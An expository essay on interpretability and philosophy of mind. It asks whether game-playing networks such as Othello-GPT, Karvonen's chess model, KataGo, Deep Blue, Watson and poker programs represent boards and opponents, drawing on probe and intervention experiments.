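In *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, Henry Shevlin and Marta Halina (2019) worried about describing AI with "rich psychological terms" such as "awareness", "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind" (the ability to attribute mental states to others). They thought that "memory" was harmless because its meanings in psychology and computing are too different to confuse, and that "learning" was broad enough to cover both people and machines.

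One of Shevlin and Halina's reasons was that scientists already disagree about when these words apply to animals. Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, because a chimpanzee might pass a test by learning a rule about behaviour without thinking about what anyone believes. Shevlin and Halina thought the same doubt applied to ToMnet, a network that learned to predict how simple simulated agents would move and passed a false-belief test. They still considered the result valuable because it showed that a system could pass such tests by predicting behaviour alone.

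They also warned that calling a program an agent, or saying it has motives, may lead people to think it has moral responsibilities. And they thought familiar words could hide what is new about machines. Image recognition programs of the time could outperform people on some medical scans yet make errors no person would, so a new word might be better than "perception" for what those programs did.

"Knowledge" and "belief" were not among their main examples of rich terms, but the same care seems appropriate. In the technical sense, the noughts-and-crosses program knows it has completed a line. If we then expect it to be able to tell Ann that it has won, we have gone back to the ordinary sense without noticing. The technical terms are safe as long as we draw only conclusions that their definitions support.

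### Knowing everything that a Go program knows

The AI safety researcher Daniel Filan challenged his colleagues to know everything about Go that KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, knows. Anyone who succeeded should be able to say, without running KataGo, how it would respond to an opponent who copied its moves. They should also be able to write a new program that played just like it without copying its parameters. Filan thought the challenge would be good practice for understanding more dangerous systems, and that people would have to work out what it means for a program to know something.

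Several people replied that they could not judge the challenge because nobody had defined it in operational terms. Filan answered that he roughly knew what it meant, because he knew what it was to know things, but he agreed that finding a better definition was part of the task. One critic suggested that much of KataGo's "knowledge" might be a weighted sum of 20,000 board features that happened to predict winning and had no simpler explanation. Another participant was willing to say that a trained network knew a lot about Go, but not that the program that trained it knew the rules. The participant compared the second claim to saying that a sorting program knows how to sort lists, when it is clearer to say that it sorts them.

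The definition used for distributed systems is exact, but it doesn't help here. The rules of Go and the current position determine who would win with perfect play, so the winner is the same in every situation compatible with KataGo's record of the game. By that definition, KataGo knows who would win even when the board is empty, and so does any program that keeps the record. Filan surely was not asking his colleagues to know that much, since KataGo itself can't work it out. He was interested in the knowledge that the program can use.

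*AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now, or does it?* (2017), a post by the Dutch research project REINS, was more pessimistic about whether we could ever extract such knowledge. It argued that people can write down and discuss what they know about Go, whereas the only way to extract AlphaGo's implicit knowledge is to play against it. Researchers have since found that they can also look for particular facts in a network's internal activity.

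One participant in the discussion of Filan's challenge proposed that a system knows a fact if it has a model that matches reality fairly well and we can extract the fact from that model fairly easily. Under this definition, KataGo doesn't know the result of perfect play from an empty Go board, because nobody can easily extract it from the program. But the definition leaves open how much work we can do to extract a fact before the knowledge counts as ours rather than the program's. Probes, the small classifiers that researchers train to read facts from a network's activity, raise the same problem, because a powerful enough probe could compute a fact that the network never used.

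## What networks trained on one game represent about the game

Nobody labels the parts of a trained network, so researchers use probes to find out what it represents about its game. They can then alter the network's activity and see whether its moves change accordingly.

### Probes and interventions

A network passes its input through a series of layers, and after each layer its activity is a list of numbers, called activations. To find out whether the activations record what stands on a certain chess square, researchers run the network on thousands of games, save the activations, and train a probe to predict the contents of the square from them. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

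P = softmax(A·W)

In one chess experiment, A was a list of 512 activations, and W was a table of weights with 13 columns, one for an empty square and one for each of the 12 kinds of piece. The score for each possibility is the sum of the activations weighted by its column. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. With only three possibilities, scores of 4, 1 and 0 would give probabilities of 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017.

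A linear probe can only compute weighted sums of a network's activations. The position of the pieces is not a weighted sum of the moves that led to it, so if a linear probe can read the position from a network that received only the moves, the network must have done most of the computation. A more powerful probe might itself compute the position from traces of the moves. To check for this, researchers train the same probe on a network with random weights and measure how much more accurate it is on the trained network.

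But even if a linear probe is accurate, the network may not use the information the probe reads. For example, a probe could tell Ann from Bob by reading the extra bit in the noughts-and-crosses program, even though no rule used that bit.

Researchers can intervene on a network's activations to test whether it uses the information a probe finds. They change the activations so that the probe's output matches a different board, then run the rest of the network without changing the input. If the network now produces moves that suit the altered board, the activations were affecting its moves as a record of the board would. If its moves stay the same, the network probably did not use what the probe was reading, although the edit may have missed a second copy of the information.

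### Othello from lists of moves

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) reports the best-known experiment of this kind, which used the game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times, so its colour may depend on moves made all over the board.

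Their network, Othello-GPT, was a small network of the same kind as the language models behind chatbots. It was trained only on lists of moves, with each square represented by one of 60 arbitrary symbols, and it learned to predict the next symbol. The data didn't include the rules or the layout of the board, such as the fact that C4 is next to B4. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, the network's top prediction in a new game was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check that it was not just recalling games, the team trained another copy without any games that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves. That copy had an error rate of only 0.02%.

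Linear probes did badly. They got at least 20% of squares wrong, which was not much better than they managed on a random network. But a slightly more powerful probe, itself a network with two layers, got as few as 1.7% wrong, while on the random network it got about 25% wrong. The team then edited the activations. To turn a white disc on E6 black, they repeatedly adjusted the activations *x*:

x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x

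L measures how far the probe's output is from the board the researchers wanted, and α sets the step size. They had to repeat the edit in later layers because those layers also used activity from before the edit. The edits changed which moves the network predicted, and they took this as evidence that the network used its record of the board.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the network represented each disc as "mine" or "yours" relative to the player to move, whereas the linear probes had been trained to detect black and white. If an activation is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", a black disc gives +1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's, so no fixed weight on that activation can separate black from white. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" read the board well, and Nanda and colleagues could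 control the network's predictions by simple addition and subtraction on its activations. The network predicted both players' moves, and the colour of "mine" changed every turn, so "mine" did not refer to the network itself.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the work with seven language models and concluded that all of them had learned the layout of the board.

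### A chess network with an editable board

Random games are unusual training data, but earlier attempts to edit an Othello network trained on human games had gone poorly. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that there had been too few human games, and turned to chess, which has many more. The network was trained only to predict the next character in the text of 16 million games from the chess website Lichess, written in the form "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3".

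The larger of Karvonen's two networks had 16 layers and 50 million weights. It made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, which plays roughly like a casual club player. In a sample of 100 of the network's games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn, so it was not replaying old games.

Karvonen trained a separate linear probe for each square. The best probes identified a square's contents correctly 99.6% of the time, compared with 74.7% for probes on a network with random weights. Probes can do fairly well even on the random network by guessing "empty", because at least half the squares on a chessboard are always empty. The gap is wider for individual pieces. On a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed pieces and false reports, the probes scored 0.996 for the opponent's bishops on the trained network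 and 0.480 on the random one. Karvonen also found an estimate of the players' skill in the trained network's activations.

For the intervention, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move, such as a white pawn on c2, and deleted it from the activations:

x′ = x + αp

Here *p* is the probe's list of weights for "my pawn on c2", and α is negative because the edit is meant to remove the pawn. The text of the game stayed the same and still implied that the pawn was there. Karvonen did this in 5,000 positions, drew five moves from the network in each, and checked whether they were legal on a board without the piece. Before the edit, only 40.5% of the moves were legal, mostly because the network kept moving the missing piece. The edit raised this to 92.0%, and for the smaller network it raised the figure from 41.0% to 90.4%.

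The edit also seems to have affected how the network moved other pieces. If it had only discouraged the network from moving that particular pawn, the other moves would still have been legal with the pawn in place. But the share of moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9% to 85.4%, partly because the network now moved other pieces onto the square it treated as empty, such as a queen from d3 to c2. Since 92.0% of the moves were legal without the piece and only 85.4% with it, at least 6.6% were legal only if the piece was gone. These moves are hard to explain unless the network used the same record when it chose moves for other pieces.

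The edit was fairly crude. It also blurred the network's record of the other pawns, and 8% of the moves were illegal even on the edited board. Still, this is much better evidence than a successful probe alone.

### Chess concepts and captured flags

In 2021 Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked in AlphaZero's network for the concepts that human players use to judge a position. Finding the board itself there would prove little, because the network receives it as input. The researchers trained probes for concepts such as king safety and threats of checkmate at many points in AlphaZero's training. Many of the concepts were hard to read from the network at the start and much easier later on.

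It is reasonable to think that AlphaZero has something like a signal for an exposed king. But a probe for king safety might succeed by detecting something related, such as the number of pawns near the king. To show that AlphaZero avoids a move because the move would expose its king, researchers would have to alter the signal and see whether AlphaZero's choice changed.

In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind probed a system that had learned from screen pixels to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena. Two teams run around a maze and try to carry off each other's flag. The researchers wrote about 200 yes-or-no questions about the state of play, such as whether the agent was carrying the flag or had recently seen its teammate. They counted the agent as knowing a fact if a simple classifier could read it accurately from the agent's internal state. Many of the facts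 met this test, and some single units responded to particular situations, such as the agent's own flag being away from its base.

The Quake result is more impressive than the board-game results in one way, because the agent saw only its own view of the maze and had to keep track of things out of sight. But the researchers' definition of knowledge is too broad for our purposes, since the unused bit in the noughts-and-crosses program would also meet it.

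### Good directions from a bad map

A high rate of legal moves is weaker evidence that a network represents the board than it seems. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full, and the only illegal move is to choose a full column. If the columns are 1,000 discs high, a program that picks columns at random will make legal moves in more than 99% of positions, although it keeps no record of the board.

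"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" (Vafa et al., 2024) proposes a stricter test. If two sequences of moves lead to the same position, a network that keeps track of the position should allow the same continuations after both. The researchers applied the test to networks trained on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The networks' next turns were legal nearly 100% of the time, and a probe could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations in more than 90% of cases. But the best network passed the test for only half of the positions, and the other two for a tenth or less. When the researchers drew the map that one network's directions implied, it included streets that pointed in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

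These faults also affected the networks' directions. A network trained on shortest routes gave valid directions for 99% of journeys. When the researchers forced a random detour at 1% of turns, this fell to 69%, and with detours at 10% of turns it fell to 8%. The network trained on random wandering still gave valid directions for 97% of journeys when half of its turns were detours.

The two versions of Othello-GPT differed in the same way. The one trained on random games passed the test for 98% of positions, and its games stayed almost perfectly legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. The one trained on championship games passed for essentially none. This makes sense, because strong players reach only a small share of the possible positions, and a network can predict their moves fairly well without learning what would happen in the rest.

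Karvonen's network also learned from human games, so it might have the same weakness. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested 24 chess networks, including some they trained on Karvonen's data. They played each network against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to draw an illegal reply. A network trained on the 16 million Lichess games made legal moves almost all the time in ordinary play, but this opponent forced an illegal move in just under 40% of games. When each game began with 60 random moves, the figure rose to 86%. Networks trained on less data almost always failed.

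Balogh and Jelasity also concluded that the board their probes read had no causal role in most of the networks. In one test, the opponent chose moves that would cause probe errors. About four-fifths of the Lichess network's illegal replies were illegal even on the board the probe decoded, so the network had a fairly good record of the board and still played illegal moves.

The apparent conflict with Karvonen's result may come from a difference in the layers studied. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while Karvonen's probes worked best at the twelfth of 16 layers, and Karvonen's edits were made in the middle layers. A network could use its record of the board in the middle layers and still carry an unused copy in the last layer, after it has chosen its move. Intervening on the middle layers of Balogh and Jelasity's networks would help to settle this.

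How much a network relies on such a record also depends on its training. *Better World Models Can Lead to Better Post-Training Performance* (2025) reports an experiment with networks that solve a Rubik's cube. The researchers edited each network's activations to represent a different arrangement of the cube. The next move suited the new arrangement more often in networks whose training had explicitly included learning how the cube changes.

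### The whole board or just the legal moves?

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, argued that the way to find out what a network has learned is to teach it something new. A person who thinks about Othello in terms of boards can quickly learn any new rule that depends on the board, and will apply it the same way however a board came about. They invented arbitrary yes-or-no tasks in which the answer depended only on the board, trained networks on a few examples, and compared the networks' answers for different games that had reached the same board. On a scale where a perfect network scores 1, a transformer (the type of network used for Othello-GPT) trained on Othello scored 0.70, and one with no Othello training scored 0.71.

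The failure was even clearer with planets. A network that had learned to predict orbits almost perfectly was then trained to predict the forces between planets and their sun. Its answers implied a different nonsensical law of gravity for each of five sets of solar systems.

The Othello networks tended to treat different boards alike when they allowed the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues also trained a network to write out the whole board, and its wrong boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the true ones. In those cases, the network had recovered enough of the board to determine the legal next moves. A transformer can use the whole list of moves for each prediction, so it may not need to carry a complete board from one move to the next.

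The editing experiments are evidence that Othello-GPT did represent the board. But a network may use a record of the board for the task it learned and make little use of it for anything else. That makes the record less like a belief, which can guide many different decisions, including ones its holder has never faced.

### Rings of stones

KataGo, the Go program in Filan's challenge, badly misjudges one kind of position. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength, even though amateurs could beat it. Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to surround a small group with a ring of stones, and then to surround the ring. KataGo played as if the ring were safe until it could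 no longer save the ring. Human experts learned the trick and used it to beat strong Go programs without a computer's help.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by training the program on positions of this kind. In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested that defence, repeated rounds of training against new attackers, and using a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the original attacker, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with other versions of the same trick.

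KataGo attacks and defends ordinary groups better than any human, even in positions that have never occurred before. It would be strange if it did this only with patterns that usually give the right answer, and nothing in the network tracked whether a group was safe. We could say that KataGo has the concept of a safe group but falsely believes that this particular ring is safe. This predicts its play very well, since a player who believed that would also leave the ring undefended. However, it doesn't explain why KataGo keeps making the same mistake about rings, even though it can look many moves ahead.

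KataGo seems to have a partial concept of group safety, which leads it to false beliefs about rings. The concept matches whether groups are safe in the shapes that come up when KataGo plays itself, but goes wrong in shapes that hardly ever come up. Similarly, a child who has learned to add but not to carry gets 23 + 45 right and 27 + 45 wrong, and we would not say that she has no idea what addition is.

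We could make any mistake count as true, including Joan's about the fox, by broadening what we claim the mistaken state means. So claiming that KataGo's state means "safe, or part of a ring" is not a good reason to deny that KataGo is mistaken.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of its world?

These experiments all concern particular networks. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, tried to prove that every sufficiently capable agent has a world model, by which they meant a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. *MetaOthello* (2026) points out that researchers discussing Othello-GPT usually use the term differently, to mean a representation of the current state.

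The theorem assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It must also have at least two actions to choose from. The agent takes instructions, which may be sequences of up to *n* goals or a choice between several such sequences. For every instruction, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. It is then possible to estimate the probability P of any change of state just from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

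√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The method is to offer the agent bets. Suppose a sticky door opens on 70% of attempts. We tell a robot to press a red or a blue button and then try the door ten times. Pressing red succeeds if the door opens at most *k* times, and pressing blue succeeds if it opens more than *k* times. A perfect robot will press blue when *k* is 6, because the door has a 65% chance of opening more than six times. It will press red when *k* is 7, because the door has a 62% chance of opening at most seven times. We can infer from where the robot switches that the door opens about 70% of the time, even if we never see the door.

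Richens and colleagues also proved that we can learn nothing about these probabilities from the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate results, even if it is perfect at its task. For the agents that the theorem does cover, they noted that it shows only that the agents' choices contain a world model. It doesn't show that the agents use the model to plan, or what they know.

The theorem doesn't apply to AlphaZero, which has one goal and takes no instructions. Chess also breaks the assumption that every position can be reached from every other, because captured pieces never return to the board. Two papers from 2026 relax other assumptions. One of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026), extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or cannot see everything, and shows that success at far fewer goals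 is enough.

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, come closer to narrow systems. They prove that an imperfect agent which responds only to the current state can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit for goals of every length. They therefore consider one change of state at a time. If an agent does well at goals that depend only on the door, its choices must contain an accurate estimate for the door, however badly it does elsewhere. The error is at most

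(1 / (2(n + 1))) · (1 / (1 − 2δ)) + (δ / (1 − 2δ)) · P(1 − P)

For the door, with *n* = 20 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 0.04, while Richens and colleagues' formula gives 0.15. The result would apply to a delivery robot that handled one door well and the rest of the building badly. But the robot would still have to accept many different instructions about the door, and a chess program accepts none. We therefore still need experiments to find out what chess networks represent.

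### How the four views read this evidence

Under the computer science definition of knowledge, a system knows whatever its state guarantees. The list of moves determines where every piece is, so any program that stores the list knows the position, including Karvonen's network with random weights. The experiments are therefore almost irrelevant under this definition, but more relevant to the proposal that a system knows a fact if we can easily extract it from an accurate model inside the system. A linear probe gives "easily" a fairly exact meaning, and by that standard the trained network knows the position and the random one doesn't.

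These experiments would not have impressed Searle, who could say that the labels "pawn" and "c2" came from the researchers, since they had to give the probe the true position in thousands of games to train it. The man in his room could subtract one list of numbers from another, and so delete a pawn from the network's representation of the board, without ever learning that the numbers stood for a pawn. But the experiments weaken Searle's suggestion that a program's symbols stand for chess because programmers decided that they should. Nobody decided which activations in Karvonen's network would stand for a pawn on c2, and the activations already had that role before anyone looked for it.

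On Dennett's view, we can say that the network has beliefs about the position without looking inside it, provided that this helps us predict its moves. Fodor thought that real beliefs must correspond to something inside, and the interventions give his view some support. After Karvonen's edit, the best way to predict the network's moves was to assume it believed the pawn was gone. The detours and the forced illegal moves matter more for Dennett's view, because they show where such predictions fail. His test allows for exceptions, so a network that makes mistakes in strange positions can still have beliefs in ordinary ones.

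The evidence matters most to philosophers who explain content by function. Probes test whether a state correlates with the position, and interventions test whether it guides the network's moves. Since the probes did much worse on untrained, random networks, training must have produced the state, very probably because it helped the network to predict moves. That comes close to meeting Dretske's conditions, although Butlin would add that a network trained only to predict the next character has no goals. It is less clear what the state is about. Othello-GPT was trained to predict the next move, and a record of the whole board was useful only as far as it helped with that. The network's state might mean "there is a black disc on E6" or only "these squares are open to the next player", just as the frog's state might mean "fly" or "food".

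## Whether a system represents who it is playing against

A chess program can keep a perfect record of the board without any information about its opponent. Most chess programs need almost no such information, because their search works the same way against everyone. Quiz and poker programs have to estimate what other players will do, but these estimates may be about players in general, players of a certain skill level, or one particular person.

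### The best reply from anyone

Computer scientists call Deep Blue's search method minimax because it looks for the move that gives the program the maximum score after the opponent picks the reply that minimizes that score.

Suppose a program scores a win as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1, and has two moves to choose from. The first leads to a draw whatever the opponent does. The second sets a trap, in which one reply wins for the opponent and every other reply loses. Minimax assumes that the opponent will find the winning reply, so it scores the trap as −1 and plays for the draw. It would do this against Kasparov and against a child. But if the opponent finds the reply with probability *p*, the trap is really worth

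(1 − p) × 1 + p × (−1) = 1 − 2p

which is better than a draw whenever *p* is below one half. Against a child who would find the reply one time in ten, the trap is worth 0.8.

Minimax gives up these gains but guarantees that, if its scores are right, no opponent can hold the program to less than the score of the move it chooses. Tesauro and colleagues note that programs for chess, draughts and backgammon normally manage without a model of the opponent, because these games offer limited scope for exploiting weak play.

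### When it pays to know the opponent

In some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average also gains nothing on average against any opponent. The table shows the average score for each choice in rock-paper-scissors against a player who chooses rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Choice | Against rock (1/2) | Against paper (1/4) | Against scissors (1/4) | Average |
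|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| Paper | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0.25 |
| Scissors | −1 | +1 | 0 | −0.25 |

A program that mixes the three choices equally scores 0 a round on average, against this player or any other. A program that always plays paper scores 0.25 a round against this player, but loses every round to somebody who notices and switches to scissors. Tesauro and colleagues point out that equal mixing is trivial to compute but not enough to win a tournament, and that the best programs adapt to what they observe.

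A rock-paper-scissors program that always plays paper doesn't represent its opponent, even if its programmer chose paper after studying the opponent's habits. Only the programmer knows those habits. Another program might count the opponent's choices and play whatever beats the most frequent one. Its counts represent the opponent's habits, because they match those habits and the program uses them for that reason.

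### Deep Blue and Kasparov

Deep Blue was more like the program that always plays paper. Its team had Kasparov in mind. According to Campbell and colleagues, the grandmaster Joel Benjamin did most of the work on the opening book, and the team prepared most extensively for the openings it expected Kasparov to play. The team also added features to the evaluation function because of problems it had seen in the 1996 games against him. His complex attacking style partly influenced its decision to search some lines much more deeply than others.

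The team could prepare the machine for Kasparov without putting anything in it that represented him. An entry in the opening book paired a position with a move, and the machine would have played that move against anyone who reached the position. None of the preparation aimed at Kasparov came up in the 1997 match.

Kasparov's past games affected Deep Blue's play more directly. When the opening book ran out, the machine gave a bonus of up to half a pawn to moves that grandmasters had played in the same position, and Kasparov's moves counted for more than those of a low-ranked master. But the machine used his choices as evidence about which moves were good, not to predict what he would do next, and it would have used them in the same way against another opponent.

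Horgan interviewed the Deep Blue team for *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move* three weeks after Kasparov won the 1996 match. The team's manager, Chung-Jen Tan, recalled that Kasparov had tried to checkmate the machine at the end of the first game, which it won. Tan said that a human player would have been scared, but that the computer had seen every move and was one step ahead. Murray Campbell added that "you can't bluff it."

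A bluff in chess is a threat that doesn't work, made in the hope that the opponent will believe it. It succeeds when the opponent takes the attacker's confidence as a sign that the threat is real. Deep Blue calculated whether the threat worked and had no state that depended on how confident Kasparov seemed. So Campbell's remark is good evidence that the machine did not represent Kasparov's state of mind. Tan told Horgan that Kasparov, by contrast, saw how strong the machine was after losing the first game and changed his strategy.

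IBM said much the same on its website for the match. In a list of differences between the two players, quoted in *Re: A Blast from the past* (Yergin, 2005), it wrote that Deep Blue "cannot evaluate its opponent's weaknesses" and does not learn from its opponent. Only the team could change how Deep Blue played, and only between games. If a different grandmaster had taken over from Kasparov halfway through a game and made the same moves, Deep Blue would have replied the same way, apart from small random variations from running its search on many processors at once.

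The contempt table, which adjusted the value of a draw, is the best candidate for a representation of the opponent in Deep Blue. Suppose the machine is a tenth of a pawn behind and can force a draw by repeating moves. It will take the draw if a draw counts as 0, but it will play on if the team expects a weak opponent and sets the value of a draw at minus a quarter of a pawn. The setting is therefore a crude estimate of how likely the opponent is to make a mistake. But the same setting would suit any player of that strength, and it could also reflect the state of the match, so it is hardly a representation of Kasparov.

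### Contempt as a difference in rating

Some later programs express contempt as a difference in Elo rating, the scale chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about 91%. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, has a network that estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. *The Lc0 v0.30.0 WDL rescale/contempt implementation* (Leela Chess Zero, 2023) describes a setting that adjusts these estimates to a rating difference that the user enters. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler, in *Setting up WDL Contempt for Leela in Nibbler*, compares it to telling Leela that his opponent is rated 400 points lower and asking for the openings that give him the best chance of winning. Leela then looks for sharper play.

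The developers suggest entering an advantage of 250 points when Leela starts the game without one of its knights. This setting gives Leela a basis for preferring moves that make things difficult for a human. A program that assumed the best reply from every opponent would rate almost any move as losing, and would have little basis for that preference.

This represents the opponent's strength, since the number stands for the difference in rating and the search uses it that way, but the representation is very limited. The number affects the evaluation of positions but not the policy network, so Leela's first suggestions are the same against every opponent, and the developers advise letting it search at least 10,000 positions for the setting to take full effect. Leela Chess Zero's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) adds that a given difference matters less when the program assumes that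 both players are stronger. None of these numbers indicates which mistakes the opponent tends to make. Leela also cannot correct the number during the game, so if a supposedly weak opponent plays brilliantly, it will still treat them as weak.

### Watson's three kinds of contestant

Watson needed to predict people much more often than a chess program does. Tesauro and colleagues built three statistical models of human players from the records of about 3,000 episodes of *Jeopardy!*. The Average Contestant model used all the ordinary games, the Champion model used the 100 players who had won most often, and the Grand Champion model used the best ten. Watson used the Grand Champion model against Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter.

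| | Average Contestant | Champion | Grand Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tries to answer an ordinary clue | 61% | 80% | 85.5% |
| Is right when trying | 87% | 89% | 91.5% |
| Answers a Daily Double correctly | 64% | 75% | 80.5% |
| Answers the final clue correctly | 50% | 60% | 66% |

The final clue, on which all players bet in secret, shows why the models mattered. Suppose Watson leads with $20,000, the second player has $14,000 and the third is far behind. The leader's usual bet is $8,001. If Watson is right, it will finish with $28,001 and win even if the second player doubles her money. But if Watson is wrong, it will drop to $11,999. So if the second player bets no more than $2,000, she will have at least $12,000 and will win whenever Watson is wrong.

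If she were certain to do that, Watson should bet only $3,000. It would finish with at least $17,000, and she would finish with at most $16,000. But if she bets everything and is right, she will have $28,000, and Watson will lose with a $3,000 bet even if it is right too. The best bet therefore depends on what she is likely to do. Watson drew about 10,000 sets of bets from its model of human players and chose the bet that won most often against them.

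The team considered calculating an equilibrium strategy, in which each player's bets are the best response to everyone else's. They decided against it partly because it would have been difficult to calculate, and partly because average contestants had not studied game theory and would not play that way. They accepted that somebody who watched Watson often enough might learn to exploit it, as somebody could exploit the program that always played paper, but contestants in the practice games had few chances to watch. The team also didn't fully trust the model, so in the first series of practice games they made Watson place the usual bet in situations like the one above. The model would have recommended the small bet in five games, and the second player did not make the cautious bet in any of them.

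For the televised match, the team added some guesses about Jennings and Rutter. They had records of only about two dozen two-game finals, so they predicted that both men would bet very aggressively on the last clue of the first game and, unless they had an overwhelming lead, on Daily Doubles. The team built these guesses into Watson as a single rule for both men. When Watson calculated whether to buzz near the end of a game, it typically used the same figures for each of them, so if they had swapped scores, it would have treated each as it had treated the other.

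So Watson represented its opponents as players of a certain type. It used some of the models during play, so this information was in the machine, whereas most of what IBM knew about Kasparov was in the heads of the Deep Blue team. The models also predicted results well. Before 55 practice games against former champions, the simulator predicted that Watson would win 72.4%, and Watson won 70.9%.

### Do poker programs adapt to the person?

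Tesauro and colleagues also wrote, wrongly, that modelling the opponent was essential for strong play at poker. Libratus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm built at Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em in 2017. Their later program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both programs got their basic strategies from self-play.

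Poker programs of this kind keep probabilities for the cards that an opponent may hold, and a bet changes those probabilities. Suppose there is 1 unit in the pot, and the opponent is equally likely to have a strong hand, which beats the program's, or a weak one, which doesn't. He bets 1 unit with all of his strong hands and half of his weak ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a bet is a bluff is

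(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) = 1/3

If the program calls, it wins 2 units when he is bluffing and loses 1 when he isn't, so on average it earns 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0, the same as folding. But if he bets with all of his weak hands, calling earns an average of 0.5 units, and if he never bluffs, calling loses 1 unit every time. Anyone who knows how often this particular player bluffs can make money from it.

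Pluribus did not adjust to the habits of the people at the table. It estimated the probabilities of an opponent's cards using betting rates from the strategy it had calculated, on the assumption that good players generally bet that way. Libratus made some use of its opponents' choices. Overnight, it calculated better responses to bet sizes that the professionals had used often and its original strategy had not covered, which fixed weaknesses in its own play but did not target weaknesses in theirs.

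In a two-player game, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average against anyone, just as choosing rock, paper or scissors with equal probability can't. That guarantee doesn't hold with six players, but Pluribus won anyway. Tesauro and colleagues were right, though, that a player who sticks to such a strategy passes up extra profit when an opponent bluffs too much or too little. Campbell's remark about bluffing doesn't apply to these programs, because a bet changes the probabilities they use, so a well-timed bluff can make them fold the better hand.

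### A network that estimates skill

The chess network that Karvonen trained on the text of games learned something about the players, although it had no built-in opponent model. Knowing how good the players are helps to predict the next move in a game between people, since beginners and masters choose different moves from the same position. Karvonen therefore trained linear probes to read the players' strength from the network's activations.

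The first probe estimated White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35, by which point there were enough moves to judge skill. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. The gap is small because most of the players were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a guess near the middle of that range was usually close. Karvonen then tried the easier task of distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time, compared with 69.3% for a probe on the random network.

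Karvonen also tested whether this information affected the network's play. One method was to average the network's activations over 2,000 games between strong players and subtract the average over 2,000 games between weak ones. The researcher can then add the difference to the network's activations to make it play as if the players were stronger, or subtract it to make it play as if they were weaker. The table shows how often the larger network then beat Stockfish's weakest setting in 5,000 games.

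| Starting position | No change | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The games in the second row open with 20 random moves, so they look like games between very bad players, and a network trained to predict moves may continue them as very bad players would. Karvonen suggests this explanation, which fits the finding that adding skill helped much more in these games than in games from the normal starting position, where the network already played about as well as it could.

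The network estimates the skill of the people in a transcript, rather than its opponent's skill in particular. It was trained to predict the moves of both sides, and the first probe was trained on White's rating, whichever side the network might later play. Lichess usually pairs players with similar ratings, so one estimate would serve for both. When the network plays White, raising the estimate seems to change how well the network itself plays, whereas an opponent model would represent the other player's skill.

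To find an opponent model, researchers would need to train a separate probe for each player's rating, using games between unequal players. They could then change only the network's estimate of the opponent's rating and see whether it set more traps. It might well, since people often play more aggressively against weaker opponents and the network learned from their games.

### Types, individuals and minds

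A program can represent an opponent as one of a type without representing any particular person. Suppose the rock-paper-scissors program that counts choices has played Ann for an hour, and then Bob takes her seat. The program will use Ann's counts against Bob. If an engineer makes it keep separate counts under each player's name, it will start new counts for Bob and use the old ones again when Ann returns. It then has a record of Ann in particular, not just of whoever has played recently.

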